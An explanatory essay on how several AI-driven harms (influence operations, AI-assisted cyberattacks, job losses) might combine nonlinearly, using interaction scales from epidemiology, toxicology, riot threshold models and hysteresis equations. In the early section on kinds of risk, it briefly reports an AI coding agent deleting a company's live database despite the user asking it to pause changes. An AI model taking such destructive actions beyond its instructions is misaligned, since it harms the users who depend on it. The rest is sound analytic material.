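# Thresholds and nonlinear effects when several AI risks interact

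## What are the risks in question, and how does a system respond to stress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm a society in several ways at once. Criminals use it to break into computers, propagandists use it to write false news, and employers use it to replace staff. Researchers study thresholds and nonlinear effects among AI risks to learn whether harms that a society could bear separately might together produce a different kind of outcome. An effect is nonlinear when it does not grow in proportion to its cause. A threshold is a level of stress around which the outcome changes sharply.

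Suppose a country suffers three such harms within a few months. Its newspapers print articles that a foreign government wrote with a chatbot under invented names. Intruders use AI tools to break into companies, a hospital group and a ministry. Employers cut jobs faster than the people who lose them can find new ones. An official could estimate the damage from each harm separately and add up the estimates, and the sum might be about right. It would be too low if the intruders took down the ministry's website just when the ministry needed it to correct the false articles. It would be too high if the harms overlapped. For example, an attack that cuts off a town's internet also cuts off the false news, and intruders have less to disrupt at a company that has already closed an office.

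Two of the imaginary country's three troubles have close counterparts in the autumn of 2026. In October OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published the stories, according to a researcher quoted in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers run AI agents on software that security professionals built to test their own defences. These tools search exhaustively and cost little, but they exploit only weaknesses that defenders already knew about, and the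 NCSC says good ordinary practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

The fast job losses in this case are so far hypothetical. US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up 71% on October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 28% of the cuts to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026), or about 21,000 jobs. But the total for the first eleven months was 41% below that of 2025, and unemployment stood at 4.1% in October. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026 among recent graduates, the group that many people expected to suffer first.

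*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), however, used payroll records and found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Both findings can be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job may take a different one and never be counted as unemployed.

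### The kinds of harm

Researchers sort AI risks in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread deployment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), and systemic risks, and treats accidents as making all three worse. Four kinds of risk matter most for how harms combine.

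Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives the example of attackers who imitate the voices of senior officials to gain access to accounts and money. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded such campaigns since April 2025.

Accidents are harms that nobody intended. In July 2025, for example, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database, even though the user had asked it to pause changes to the code.

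Failures among interacting agents occur when AI systems react to one another or go wrong in step. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, give the example of financial institutions whose models learned from similar data, so that they move together and amplify market swings in times of stress. (This is a mechanism that they describe, where the deleted database is an event that happened.)

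Some social effects build up slowly through ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust AI output without enough scrutiny.

The boundaries between these kinds of risk are loose, and Grey and Segerie expect most real-world AI risks to involve several causes at once. That is plausible, though a harm with several causes may be no larger than those causes would have produced separately. The kinds also differ in pace. The agent's mistake with the database was a single event, whereas a decline in critical thinking might take years to become visible. A fast harm can therefore strike a society that a slow harm has already weakened, or one that has had time to adapt to the slow harm.

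### Stress and response

A stressor is anything that pushes a system toward a worse state, such as a flood of false articles or a rise in cyberattacks. The system may be a company, a market, a country's news media or a whole society. The response curve shows how much harm results from a given amount of a stressor. If every additional attack does as much damage as the one before, the curve is a straight line. The curve flattens if each additional attack does less damage, for example because there is little left to damage, and gets steeper if each does more.

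One reason a curve gets steeper is that response capacity, meaning the people, institutions and systems that detect, contain and repair harm, is limited. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) opens with the case of Sygnia, an Israeli cybersecurity company. When a client in Asia reported a breach on October 29, 2026, Guy Segal of Sygnia realised that the company had hit its limit. If a firm has ten teams that can each deal with one break-in a week, the first ten victims that week get help at once and harm rises steadily. The eleventh victim has to wait while the intruder stays in the network, so the eleventh break-in does more damage than the tenth even if the attack is identical.

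It is unclear how much of the industry this describes. A victim turned away by one firm can try another, and firms can hire more staff. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reported that not all security companies agree that they are struggling to keep up. But Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, describes defenders who face newly found vulnerabilities and false alarms as well as attacks. False alarms take time to check even though they do no damage to a network.

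Response capacity also covers much more than security firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "societal resilience" to mean a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, and includes sturdier infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can deal with new threats. Countries seem to have built this unevenly. The World Internet Conference looked at 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. One stressor can use up the capacity needed to respond to another, but only if both draw on the same people. A wave of redundancies, for example, adds work for employment offices but takes nothing directly from the staff who clear malware from hospital computers.

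How a system responds after the first damage depends on feedback, a loop in which a change affects its own cause. In reinforcing feedback, a change leads to more of the same change. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the predictions, which shifts actual prices, and the new prices are used in the next round of predictions. The paper also describes power cuts that cause internet outages, which cause further power cuts.

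In balancing feedback, a change sets off effects that reduce it. After the agent deleted the live database, the coding platform hurried to add safeguards that made the same damage less likely, such as separating development databases from the ones businesses depend on. Balancing feedback may also limit the attacks that the NCSC describes, because attackers who use the new tools more heavily leave more traces, which gives defenders more chances to notice and block them. The NCSC warns that future tools may leave fewer traces, which would weaken this feedback.

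Most systems contain both kinds of loop, and a ball at the bottom of a valley can show how they work together. The ball's position represents the condition of the system, such as how many of a country's companies can trade normally. If a small push moves the ball up one side, the slope, which represents balancing feedback, brings it back. The bottom of the valley is a stable state, a condition to which the system returns after a small disturbance.

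A stressor can push the ball or change the shape of the valley. A single break-in is a push. Losing experienced security staff flattens the valley's sides, so a push of the same size moves the ball further and the ball takes longer to return. Some landscapes have a second valley behind a ridge, and a ball that gets over the ridge rolls down the far side by itself. The ridge represents a tipping point. In a landscape with only one valley, the ball comes back even after a hard push, though perhaps slowly and after great harm. We can't tell from the picture which landscape a real society has, so any claim of a second valley needs evidence from how that society behaves.

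### Three claims about combined harms

The World Internet Conference says AI risks can "accumulate, interact and amplify one another". Statements like this can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that harms occur at the same time, that one harm makes another worse, or that together they move the system into a different state.

Dates and counts from the same place are enough to show that harms occur at the same time. The evidence from autumn 2026 doesn't quite show this, because the rise in AI-assisted attacks was observed in Britain, the job cuts were in the United States, and the Iranian operatives targeted outlets around the world. A researcher would need figures for a single country to show that it was under all three stresses, and for the United States, the job-loss figures would be the weak part of that evidence.

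Showing that one harm makes another worse requires comparing the size of the second harm with and without the first. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online that falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The video was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its falsehoods. Jessica Brandt, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, argues that a chatbot can give such a story a credibility that no social media post could match. It is clear how one party's misuse led to a malfunction in other companies' products, but not how large the effect was. Measuring it would require comparing belief in the accusation among people who had seen only the video with belief among people who had also asked a chatbot.

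The effect may also run in the opposite direction. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, although most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video. Asking a chatbot may therefore leave a voter better informed about an old rumour but not about a new fake video. When two harms affect each other, their combined effect can be smaller or larger than a stated rule for "no interaction" predicts. A larger effect is called synergistic.

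The claim that harms together move a system into a different state requires still more. The evidence would have to show that the system stays in its new condition after the stressors ease, or at least identify the feedback that would keep it there. Hacker and colleagues make a similar distinction in their criteria for systemic risk, which list harm that exceeds the sum of its parts separately from harm that may be irreversible. The argument that AI-driven harms could cause a society to collapse is a claim about a change of state. Proof that chatbots make disinformation more persuasive would support one step in that argument. Balancing feedback could still halt the decline, leaving the society worse off than before but stable.

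### Two meanings of "risk"

Writers use the word "risk" for two quantities. One is the probability of a given event. Hacker and colleagues, for example, quote Kaufman and Scott's well-known definition of systemic risk in finance as "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system". The other is the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 billion and a 1-in-2 chance of losing $20 million have the same expected loss, $10 million, although the second event is fifty times as likely.

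Combined stress can change either the probability of a harmful event or the loss it causes without changing the other. In the imaginary country, false articles about the hospital group would not make a break-in there more likely, but they could increase the loss from one if patients believed them and stayed away after the computers were working again. If some programmers who had lost their jobs turned to crime, break-ins would become more frequent, but the loss from each would stay the same. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. Greater scale mainly raises the probability that a given organisation is attacked. Greater speed can raise the loss once an intruder is inside, because defenders have less time to act.

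## When is a combined effect more than the sum of its parts?

Suppose that a hospital group normally has a 1% chance of a serious computer failure in any given year. A surge in AI-assisted break-ins would raise the chance to 3%, and redundancies among the group's security staff would raise it to 4%. If both happened at once, the chance would be 12%. (All four figures are invented.)

| | Full security staff | After redundancies |
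|---|---|---|
| Normal level of attacks | 1% | 4% |
| Surge in attacks | 3% | 12% |

One analyst starts from the 1% baseline and adds the separate increases, 2 points for the surge and 3 points for the redundancies. That predicts 6%, but the true figure is 12%, so the analyst reports a strong synergy. A colleague notices that the surge triples the chance of failure and the redundancies quadruple it. Multiplying the baseline by three and then by four predicts exactly 12%, so the colleague reports no interaction. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about what two stressors would do together if neither changed the effect of the other. "More than the sum of its parts" has no definite meaning until someone states a rule for that.

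### Adding and multiplying

Both rules are standard in epidemiology, the study of what causes disease in populations. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) write p₀₀ for the probability of the outcome with neither stressor, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for the probabilities with only one, and p₁₁ for the probability with both. On the additive scale, the interaction is p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, where zero means no interaction. For the hospital group, it is 12 − 3 − 4 + 1, or 6 points. On the multiplicative scale, the interaction is (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁), where 1 means no interaction. For the hospital group, it is 1.

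The two rules can't both give "no interaction" if each stressor has an effect on its own. Their predictions differ by (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀) / p₀₀, which is zero only if one of the stressors has no effect alone. For the hospital group this is 2 × 3 / 1, which is why the analysts differ by 6 points. VanderWeele and Knol point out that finding an interaction on some scale is therefore not very interesting, because it means only that both stressors have an effect. The same is true of a general statement that AI risks interact.

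VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both the additive and multiplicative measures, but they think leaving out the additive one is usually a mistake, because policy depends on it. Suppose a government can pay to restore the security staff of 100 hospital groups. If it picks groups facing a normal level of attacks, each group's annual chance of failure falls from 4% to 1%, which prevents three failures a year on average. If it picks groups facing a surge, the chance falls from 12% to 3%, which prevents nine. The multiplicative measure doesn't show this difference, because restoring the staff divides the risk by four in both cases.

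Comparing ratios can even favor the wrong group for treatment. In one of VanderWeele and Knol's examples, a drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 9% in patients with another. The ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses cure three extra people in that group and five in the second. Researchers rarely report additive measures, which would show this difference. Among 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, 61% looked at interaction in some way, but only one study reported an additive measure, probably because standard software produces the multiplicative one automatically.

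So the additive scale is the right one for someone who counts failures, deaths or dollars and can't help everybody, but it assumes that the background risk will stay the same. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulated a company that tests a mentoring programme during a pandemic. Mentoring cuts the share of remote workers who quit from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the share of on-site workers who quit from 46.0% to 32.1%. During the pandemic, the company keeps more people by mentoring on-site workers. But if they are quitting mainly because of the pandemic, the 13.9-point gain will not last, and it may later be better to mentor remote workers, whose risk fell by 76% rather than 30%. The same caution applies to the hospital example, because the government prevents nine failures only while the surge continues.

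### Smoking and asbestos

Smoking and asbestos both cause lung cancer, and researchers have argued for decades about how the two combine. VanderWeele and Knol use data from Hilt and colleagues (1986), in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. Adding the separate increases predicts a combined risk of 1.51%, and multiplying the relative risks predicts 5.79%. The observed 4.50% lies between them, so the same data are evidence of synergy under the additive rule and of antagonism under the multiplicative rule.

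Other studies fall at different points between the two predictions. Hammond and colleagues followed US insulation workers and published their results in 1979. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes the effect they found as almost purely multiplicative. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, discuss a study by Gustavsson and colleagues from 2002 in which the combined risk was much closer to the additive prediction. Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues (2015), in *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, pooled ten studies that compared lung cancer patients with other people. The table gives each risk as a multiple of the risk for people with neither exposure. (The pooled figures are odds ratios, which are close to relative risks when a disease is rare.)

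| Data | Asbestos only | Smoking only | Both | Additive prediction | Multiplicative prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, 1979 | 5.2 | 10.9 | 53 | 15 | 56 |
| Hilt, 1986 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 40.9 | 13.7 | 52.6 |
| Gustavsson, 2002 | 10.2 | 21.7 | 43.1 | 30.9 | 221.3 |
| Ngamwong and colleagues, ten studies | 1.7 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 9.6 |

These differences matter for policy even when people agree to use the additive scale. VanderWeele and Knol conclude from Hilt's data that removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives. In Gustavsson's data, the excess over the additive prediction was small enough to be due to chance. Berrington de González and Cox conclude that asbestos workers need no special programme to help them stop smoking, because smoking adds about as much to their risk as to anyone else's.

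The larger bodies of evidence suggest an effect somewhat greater than the sum. In *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis*, Olsson, Vermeulen and colleagues (2017) combined 14 studies with 16,901 lung cancer patients. Among men, the joint effect of asbestos and smoking was more than additive and did not differ detectably from multiplicative. But when Ngamwong and colleagues pooled seven studies that had followed workers over time, the excess risk from both exposures was only 1.11 times the sum of the separate excesses, and the joint risk was about half of what multiplying the separate risks would predict.

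The review *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* reports that a study of Quebec asbestos miners found neither kind of interaction. That can't be true if both exposures raise the risk, so the study probably had too few cases to tell the rules apart. If the answer is still this uncertain for two well-measured causes of one disease, we shouldn't expect to learn how two AI-driven harms interact from a few months of incident reports.

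### Something from "nothing"

In toxicology, response curves are usually S-shaped, so doubling the dose of even a single chemical usually doesn't double its effect. Kortenkamp, in *Endocrine Disruption*, describes three ways to predict what a mixture will do if its components neither strengthen nor weaken one another's effects.

Effect summation simply adds the separate effects, which is reliable only if the response curves are straight lines. Independent action is for chemicals that work in different ways, and it multiplies the chances of escaping harm. If each of two chemicals would harm 15% of a group, 85% of 85%, or about 72%, escape both, and the mixture harms 28%. (For the hospital group, independent action predicts a 5.9% chance of failure. This is almost the same as the additive 6%, because the probabilities are small.)

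Toxicologists use dose addition, also called concentration addition, for chemicals that act on the same biological target. It treats them as stronger and weaker versions of one substance, so one can replace another if the dose is adjusted for strength. For example, if a full dose of either of two chemicals produces a 10% effect, combining half a dose of each should also produce 10%.

The choice between these rules decided how to interpret a well-known experiment. In *Something from "nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) tested eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A and genistein. They used yeast cells engineered to react when a chemical activates the oestrogen receptor. From each chemical's response curve, they estimated the concentration that produces 1% of the maximum effect, which is too small an effect to measure directly. Then they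 mixed all eight, each at half its estimated concentration. Because each dose was adjusted for the chemical's strength, no single chemical dominated.

Each chemical alone had an effect too small to detect, but the mixture had a substantial one. Effect summation and independent action both predicted a much smaller effect than the researchers observed, so anyone using either rule would have concluded that the chemicals acted synergistically. Dose addition predicted the result very well.

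A combined effect can exceed the sum of its parts without any synergy, because of the shape of the response curve. Suppose that at low doses the effect grows with the square of the dose, and that one dose produces a 1% effect. Half that dose produces 0.25%, and adding up eight such effects gives 2%. But eight half-doses make four full doses, and four times the dose has sixteen times the effect, or 16%. The result would be the same if all eight half-doses were of a single chemical, so the excess isn't evidence that different chemicals interact. With a straight response curve, both calculations would give 4%. An upward bend in the curve is therefore enough to make a mixture exceed the sum of its separate effects, even if there is no threshold.

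The "nothing" in the title does not necessarily mean zero effect. Toxicologists often treat the highest tested dose with no statistically significant effect as harmless. Kortenkamp's group checked this for a form of the pesticide DDT in a different test, and estimated that such a concentration produced about 9% of the maximum response. Small effects can add up even if the chemicals act independently. One hundred agents that each produce 1% of the maximum effect would together produce 63%.

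*Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* (Brian, Harris and colleagues, 2005) reports the same pattern in living animals. The researchers exposed minnows to five oestrogenic chemicals, each at one-fifth of the concentration that produces half the maximum response. None had a significant effect alone. Under dose addition, the mixture should produce about half the maximum response, and the result was consistent with that.

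Real synergies may exist too. *Synergistic Disruption of External Male Sex Organ Development by a Mixture* reports an experiment with four chemicals that block male hormones. Dose addition approximately predicted the changes in several measures, such as prostate weight, but the same mixture had a synergistic effect on the external sex organs. In the 1990s, researchers also reported very large synergies between pairs of oestrogenic pesticides, but those results were withdrawn because of problems reproducing them.

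Dose addition may be the better starting point for combining social stressors that draw on the same response capacity, such as break-ins at hospitals and at banks, because they resemble chemicals with a shared target. Independent action may suit break-ins and false articles better. This is only an analogy, since nobody has measured response curves for AI-driven harms as Silva and her colleagues did for their eight chemicals.

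### Interactions that survive a change of scale

The hospital group's 6-point excess disappears if the probabilities are converted to logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Statisticians call an interaction removable if it disappears on some new scale that keeps the values in the same order, even if the distances between them change.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The starting speed and the increase therefore interact when the effect is measured in minutes, but not when it is measured in kilometres per hour.

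The driver cares about minutes. Deaths, dollars and hours without a working hospital are similarly natural units, so a synergy measured in them matters even if it would disappear on a logarithmic scale. Many social outcomes have no such unit. A survey might ask people to rate their trust in the news from 1 to 7, but nobody knows whether a fall from 6 to 5 is as large a loss of trust as a fall from 3 to 2. If false articles and job losses together lowered the average rating by more than the sum of their separate effects, the excess might come from the rating scale rather than from how the two stressors combine.

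Changing the scale can't remove an interaction in which an effect reverses direction. Berrington de González and Cox give an example from the Million Women Study in Britain. Among women of normal weight, those who had ever used a certain type of hormone-replacement therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of those who had never used it. Among obese women, users had 0.67 times the risk of non-users. To remove this interaction, a new scale would have to make the therapy shift the risk by the same amount in both groups, but a scale that keeps the values in order can't turn an increase into a decrease.

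A cyberattack that cut off a town's internet would be a reversal of this kind if it normally did harm but did more good than harm during a flood of false news. Reversals are rare, however, and Berrington de González and Cox warn that people who count only reversals as interactions would overlook other important interactions.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also describe interactions on the border between removable and non-removable. One such case is a pair of stressors that have no effect separately but cause harm together. If the hospital group's chance of failure were 1% with neither stressor, 1% with either one alone and 12% with both, no change of scale could remove the interaction, because two zero effects add up to zero on every scale. But if each stressor alone raised the chance even slightly, to 1.01%, a sufficiently contrived scale could remove it. A claim that two stressors are "harmless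 alone" is therefore much stronger if it means that they have exactly no effect than if it means that no one has detected an effect.

### Expected losses always add

Expected losses are simpler to combine than probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that the expected total of several losses equals the sum of the separate expected losses, even if the losses tend to happen together. The losses must be in the same units, cover the same period and not count any damage twice.

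Suppose there are two possible losses of 10 each, say in billions of dollars, and each has a 10% chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss from each is 1, so the expected total is 2. The following table gives the chance of each total if the losses never coincide, are independent, or always coincide.

| | Total of 0 | Total of 10 | Total of 20 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 80% | 20% | 0% | 2 |
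| Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | 2 |
| Always coincide | 90% | 0% | 10% | 2 |

The average loss is the same in every row, but the chance of losing 20 ranges from 0 to 10%. An insurer with reserves of 15 would never run out of money in the first row, but in the last it would run out in one year in ten, on average. Dependence between losses can therefore make a disaster much more likely without changing the expected loss. It also makes a year with no losses more likely, so a run of quiet years is weak evidence about whether the losses would coincide.

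Sienicki and Sienicki add the condition that each expected loss has to be assessed within the system where the losses interact. Suppose two losses each have an independent 10% chance of happening and normally cost 10, but the second costs 30 if the first has already happened, because the repair crews are busy. The expected cost of the second loss is then 9% of 10 plus 1% of 30, or 1.2, and the expected total is 2.2. An analyst who studied each loss in isolation would add the results correctly but get 2, because the estimate for the second loss was too low.

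Adding the separate expected costs can also overstate the total. If the first loss left nothing for the second to damage, the second would have an expected cost of only 0.9, and the total would be 1.9. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for interactions that make a disruption worse and for others that help institutions contain it. They describe a path to catastrophe in which separately manageable disturbances coincide, reinforce one another and weaken the ability to respond, but they don't claim that this path is more likely than a single overwhelming disturbance.

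## How does a tipping point differ from a proportional effect?

Lenton's *Tipping points and the Earth's system* describes a tipping point as a point at which a small change makes a big difference to a system, so that output is not proportional to input. But a response can be disproportionate without tipping, as in the example of the eight half-doses. It helps to distinguish five kinds of response, using a test to separate each from the one before.

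### Five kinds of response

A response is proportional if doubling the stress always doubles the harm, so its graph is a straight line. If a shop loses $500 for every hour its card reader is broken, ten hours cost it $5,000.

If the response is curved but smooth, doubling the load may more than double the harm. Suppose that harm equals the square of the load on a system. Loads of 3 and 4 that arrive separately do 9 and 16 units of harm, or 25 in total. If they arrive together, the load is 7 and the harm is 49, almost twice as much. The curve still has no threshold, because the harm added by each unit of load rises steadily. The seventh unit adds 13 units of harm, the eighth adds 15 and the ninth adds 17.

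At a sharp but reversible threshold, one small increase in stress adds far more harm than the equal increases just before and after it, and that harm goes away when the stress drops back. For example, a video call runs well until other people on the same connection use so much of it that the picture freezes, and the picture comes back when they use slightly less. To tell this from a smooth curve, a researcher has to measure the harm at closely spaced levels of stress and find the step where it jumps.

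A shallow lake can have a tipping point with hysteresis. Fertiliser that washes into the lake feeds algae, which cloud the water and kill the plants on the bottom. Those plants competed with the algae and held the sediment in place, so losing them helps the algae spread further. According to Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, restoring clear water typically means cutting the inflow of nutrients far below the level at which the lake turned cloudy, or removing sediment. The test for such a tipping point is therefore to lower the stress slowly and see whether the system recovers at the level where it changed. Börner and Dijkstra, in *To tip or not to tip*, point out that even a system with a purely linear response can lag behind a quick reversal if it has inertia. Such a lag doesn't show that the system has tipped, just as a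 stone wall can still be warm in the evening only because it cools slowly.

Some changes don't reverse even when the stress is removed completely. If the cloudy water killed the last fish of a species found only in that lake, clean water would not bring the species back. Testing for this means removing the stress and waiting, so the result depends on how long we wait. Abrams and colleagues treat persistence as a matter of degree. A collapsed ice sheet would stay lost for millennia, which is permanent for practical purposes, whereas people who have all joined one messaging platform can leave it fairly quickly if they coordinate.

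While a stress is still rising, a reversible threshold, a tipping point and a permanent change can all produce the same data. Britain's NCSC, for example, has observed AI-assisted attacks while they were increasing, so we can't tell from its observations how much of the damage would remain if the attacks became rarer.

### A crowd in a square

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for a third, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two lead the person with threshold 2 to join, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

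If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, one person breaks a window and nobody follows. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as respectable citizens with one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Nearly identical systems can produce very different outcomes, so the size of an outcome is poor evidence about the people or parts that produced it.

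The second crowd also has two stable states, if we assume that people leave a riot by the same rule they use to join it. Suppose an outsider walks into the square and breaks another window. Two people are now rioting, so both people with threshold 2 join, then those with thresholds 3 and 4, and so on until everyone is rioting. The riot continues after the outsider goes home, because each of the 100 rioters still sees 99 others, enough to meet everyone's threshold.

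The large riot in the first crowd is also fragile. When simulations for Granovetter's paper had people give extra weight to what their friends were doing, the most common result was a single rioter for most of the settings tested. Chance differences in who gathers can also prevent a large riot. If crowds of 100 gather at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, 37% contain nobody who would start a riot. Another 14% contain just one person who would start a riot and nobody with threshold 1, so about half of all crowds end with one rioter or none.

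This unpredictability depends on assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let simulated people make occasional mistakes, at an average rate of about 3% in one version, and most of the unpredictability disappeared. Someone with threshold 2 may join when only one person is rioting, which closes the gap. The effect grew with the size of the group. A gap is therefore less likely to stop a chain of events in a large society where people make mistakes than in Granovetter's square. The outcome becomes easier to predict but not milder, since some riots that a gap would have stopped now go ahead.

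In another version of the crowd, the jump doesn't depend on one missing person. Granovetter gave the 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, then widened the curve while keeping the average the same. As the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the thresholds vary) rises to about 12.2, the number of rioters grows gradually to about six. Just beyond that point, it leaps to nearly 100. A riot of nearly 100 people would already have been stable before the leap, but a crowd that started from zero could not reach that size because it stopped growing at a lower stable number, which disappears at about 12.2.

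### How hysteresis arises

A jump of this kind needs strong enough reinforcing feedback. Abrams and colleagues describe the feedback's strength by the loop gain, which is how much further change one unit of change causes on each trip around the loop. They report that 1°C of Arctic warming melts enough sea ice to add another 0.3 to 0.5°C. With a gain of 0.5, each addition is half the one before (0.5°C, 0.25°C, 0.125°C and so on), so the initial 1°C of warming levels off at about 2°C. A change keeps itself going only if the gain is at least 1.

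The simplest equation with a tipping point and hysteresis is

dx/dt = c + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, with higher values being worse, c is the stress, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. Zero is the middle of each scale, so a negative c means low stress. The term x is reinforcing feedback because it pushes the state away from zero, and pushes harder as the state gets further away. The term −x³ is balancing feedback. It is weak near zero but stronger than the reinforcing term once x is above 1 or below −1.

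The system is at rest when dx/dt is zero, so c = x³ − x. If c is 0, the system has three rest points: −1, 0 and 1. The points at −1 and 1 are stable. The point at 0 is an unstable boundary between them, since a system slightly above 0 moves up to 1 and one slightly below moves down to −1.

A plot of x³ − x against x shows where a stable state disappears. The curve rises to a peak, falls to a trough and rises again. Its slope, 3x² − 1, is zero at the peak, where x = −0.577, and at the trough, where x = 0.577. Putting these values into x³ − x gives c = 0.385 at the peak and c = −0.385 at the trough. The lower state lies on the part of the curve to the left of the peak, so it can't exist if c is above 0.385. The upper state lies to the right of the trough, so it can't exist if c is below −0.385.

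| Stress c | Lower (good) state | Ridge | Upper (bad) state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | none | none |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | none | none | 1.16 |

Suppose c starts at −0.4 and rises slowly. The state gets gradually worse, from −1.16 to −0.58, until c reaches 0.385. Then the good state disappears and x climbs to about 1.15 without any further increase in stress. If an official then lowers c to 0.3, which was tolerable before, x falls only to 1.13. The system stays in the bad state until c drops below −0.385. This effect is called hysteresis. A small final increase in stress set off the change, but stress has to fall by 0.77 to undo it. Between −0.385 and 0.385 both states are possible, and which one the system is in depends on its history.

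The same equation can produce a permanent change. If removing every source of stress lowered c only to −0.3, the official could not restore the good state by reducing stress. Someone would have to push x itself back over the ridge, as a lake manager does by removing sediment.

If we picture the system as a ball in a valley, rising stress tilts the landscape until the bottom of the good valley and the ridge beside it meet and vanish. Mathematicians call this a fold or saddle-node bifurcation. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most studied tipping mechanism but only one of many, and notes that complex ecosystems usually have no landscape in this exact sense. The equation shows that two competing feedbacks and one stressor are enough to produce hysteresis.

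### Three routes over a tipping point

In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguish three ways a system can tip. In one, a slow change in conditions removes the state the system was in, as when c rises to 0.385.

Random shocks can also carry a system over the ridge while its old state still exists. At c = 0, a shock has to move x by more than 1 to do this. At c = 0.3, the good state is at −0.79 and the ridge is at −0.34, so a shock of 0.45 is enough. The two routes therefore often work together, as a slow stress brings the ridge closer and an ordinary accident then pushes the system over it. Hastings and colleagues treat a single large shock as a separate route from constant small ones.

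The third route is change that is too fast for the system to follow. Suppose the whole landscape slides sideways at 2 metres a month, and the ball rolls toward the bottom of its valley at a monthly speed equal to half its distance from the bottom. The ball settles 4 metres behind the bottom, where it also moves at 2 metres a month. If the ridge is 5 metres behind the bottom, the ball stays in its valley. If the landscape slides at 3 metres a month, the ball needs to be 6 metres behind to match its speed, so the ridge passes underneath and the ball rolls into the next valley. The valley never disappeared or became shallower, and the ball would have stayed in it if the landscape had moved the same distance more slowly.

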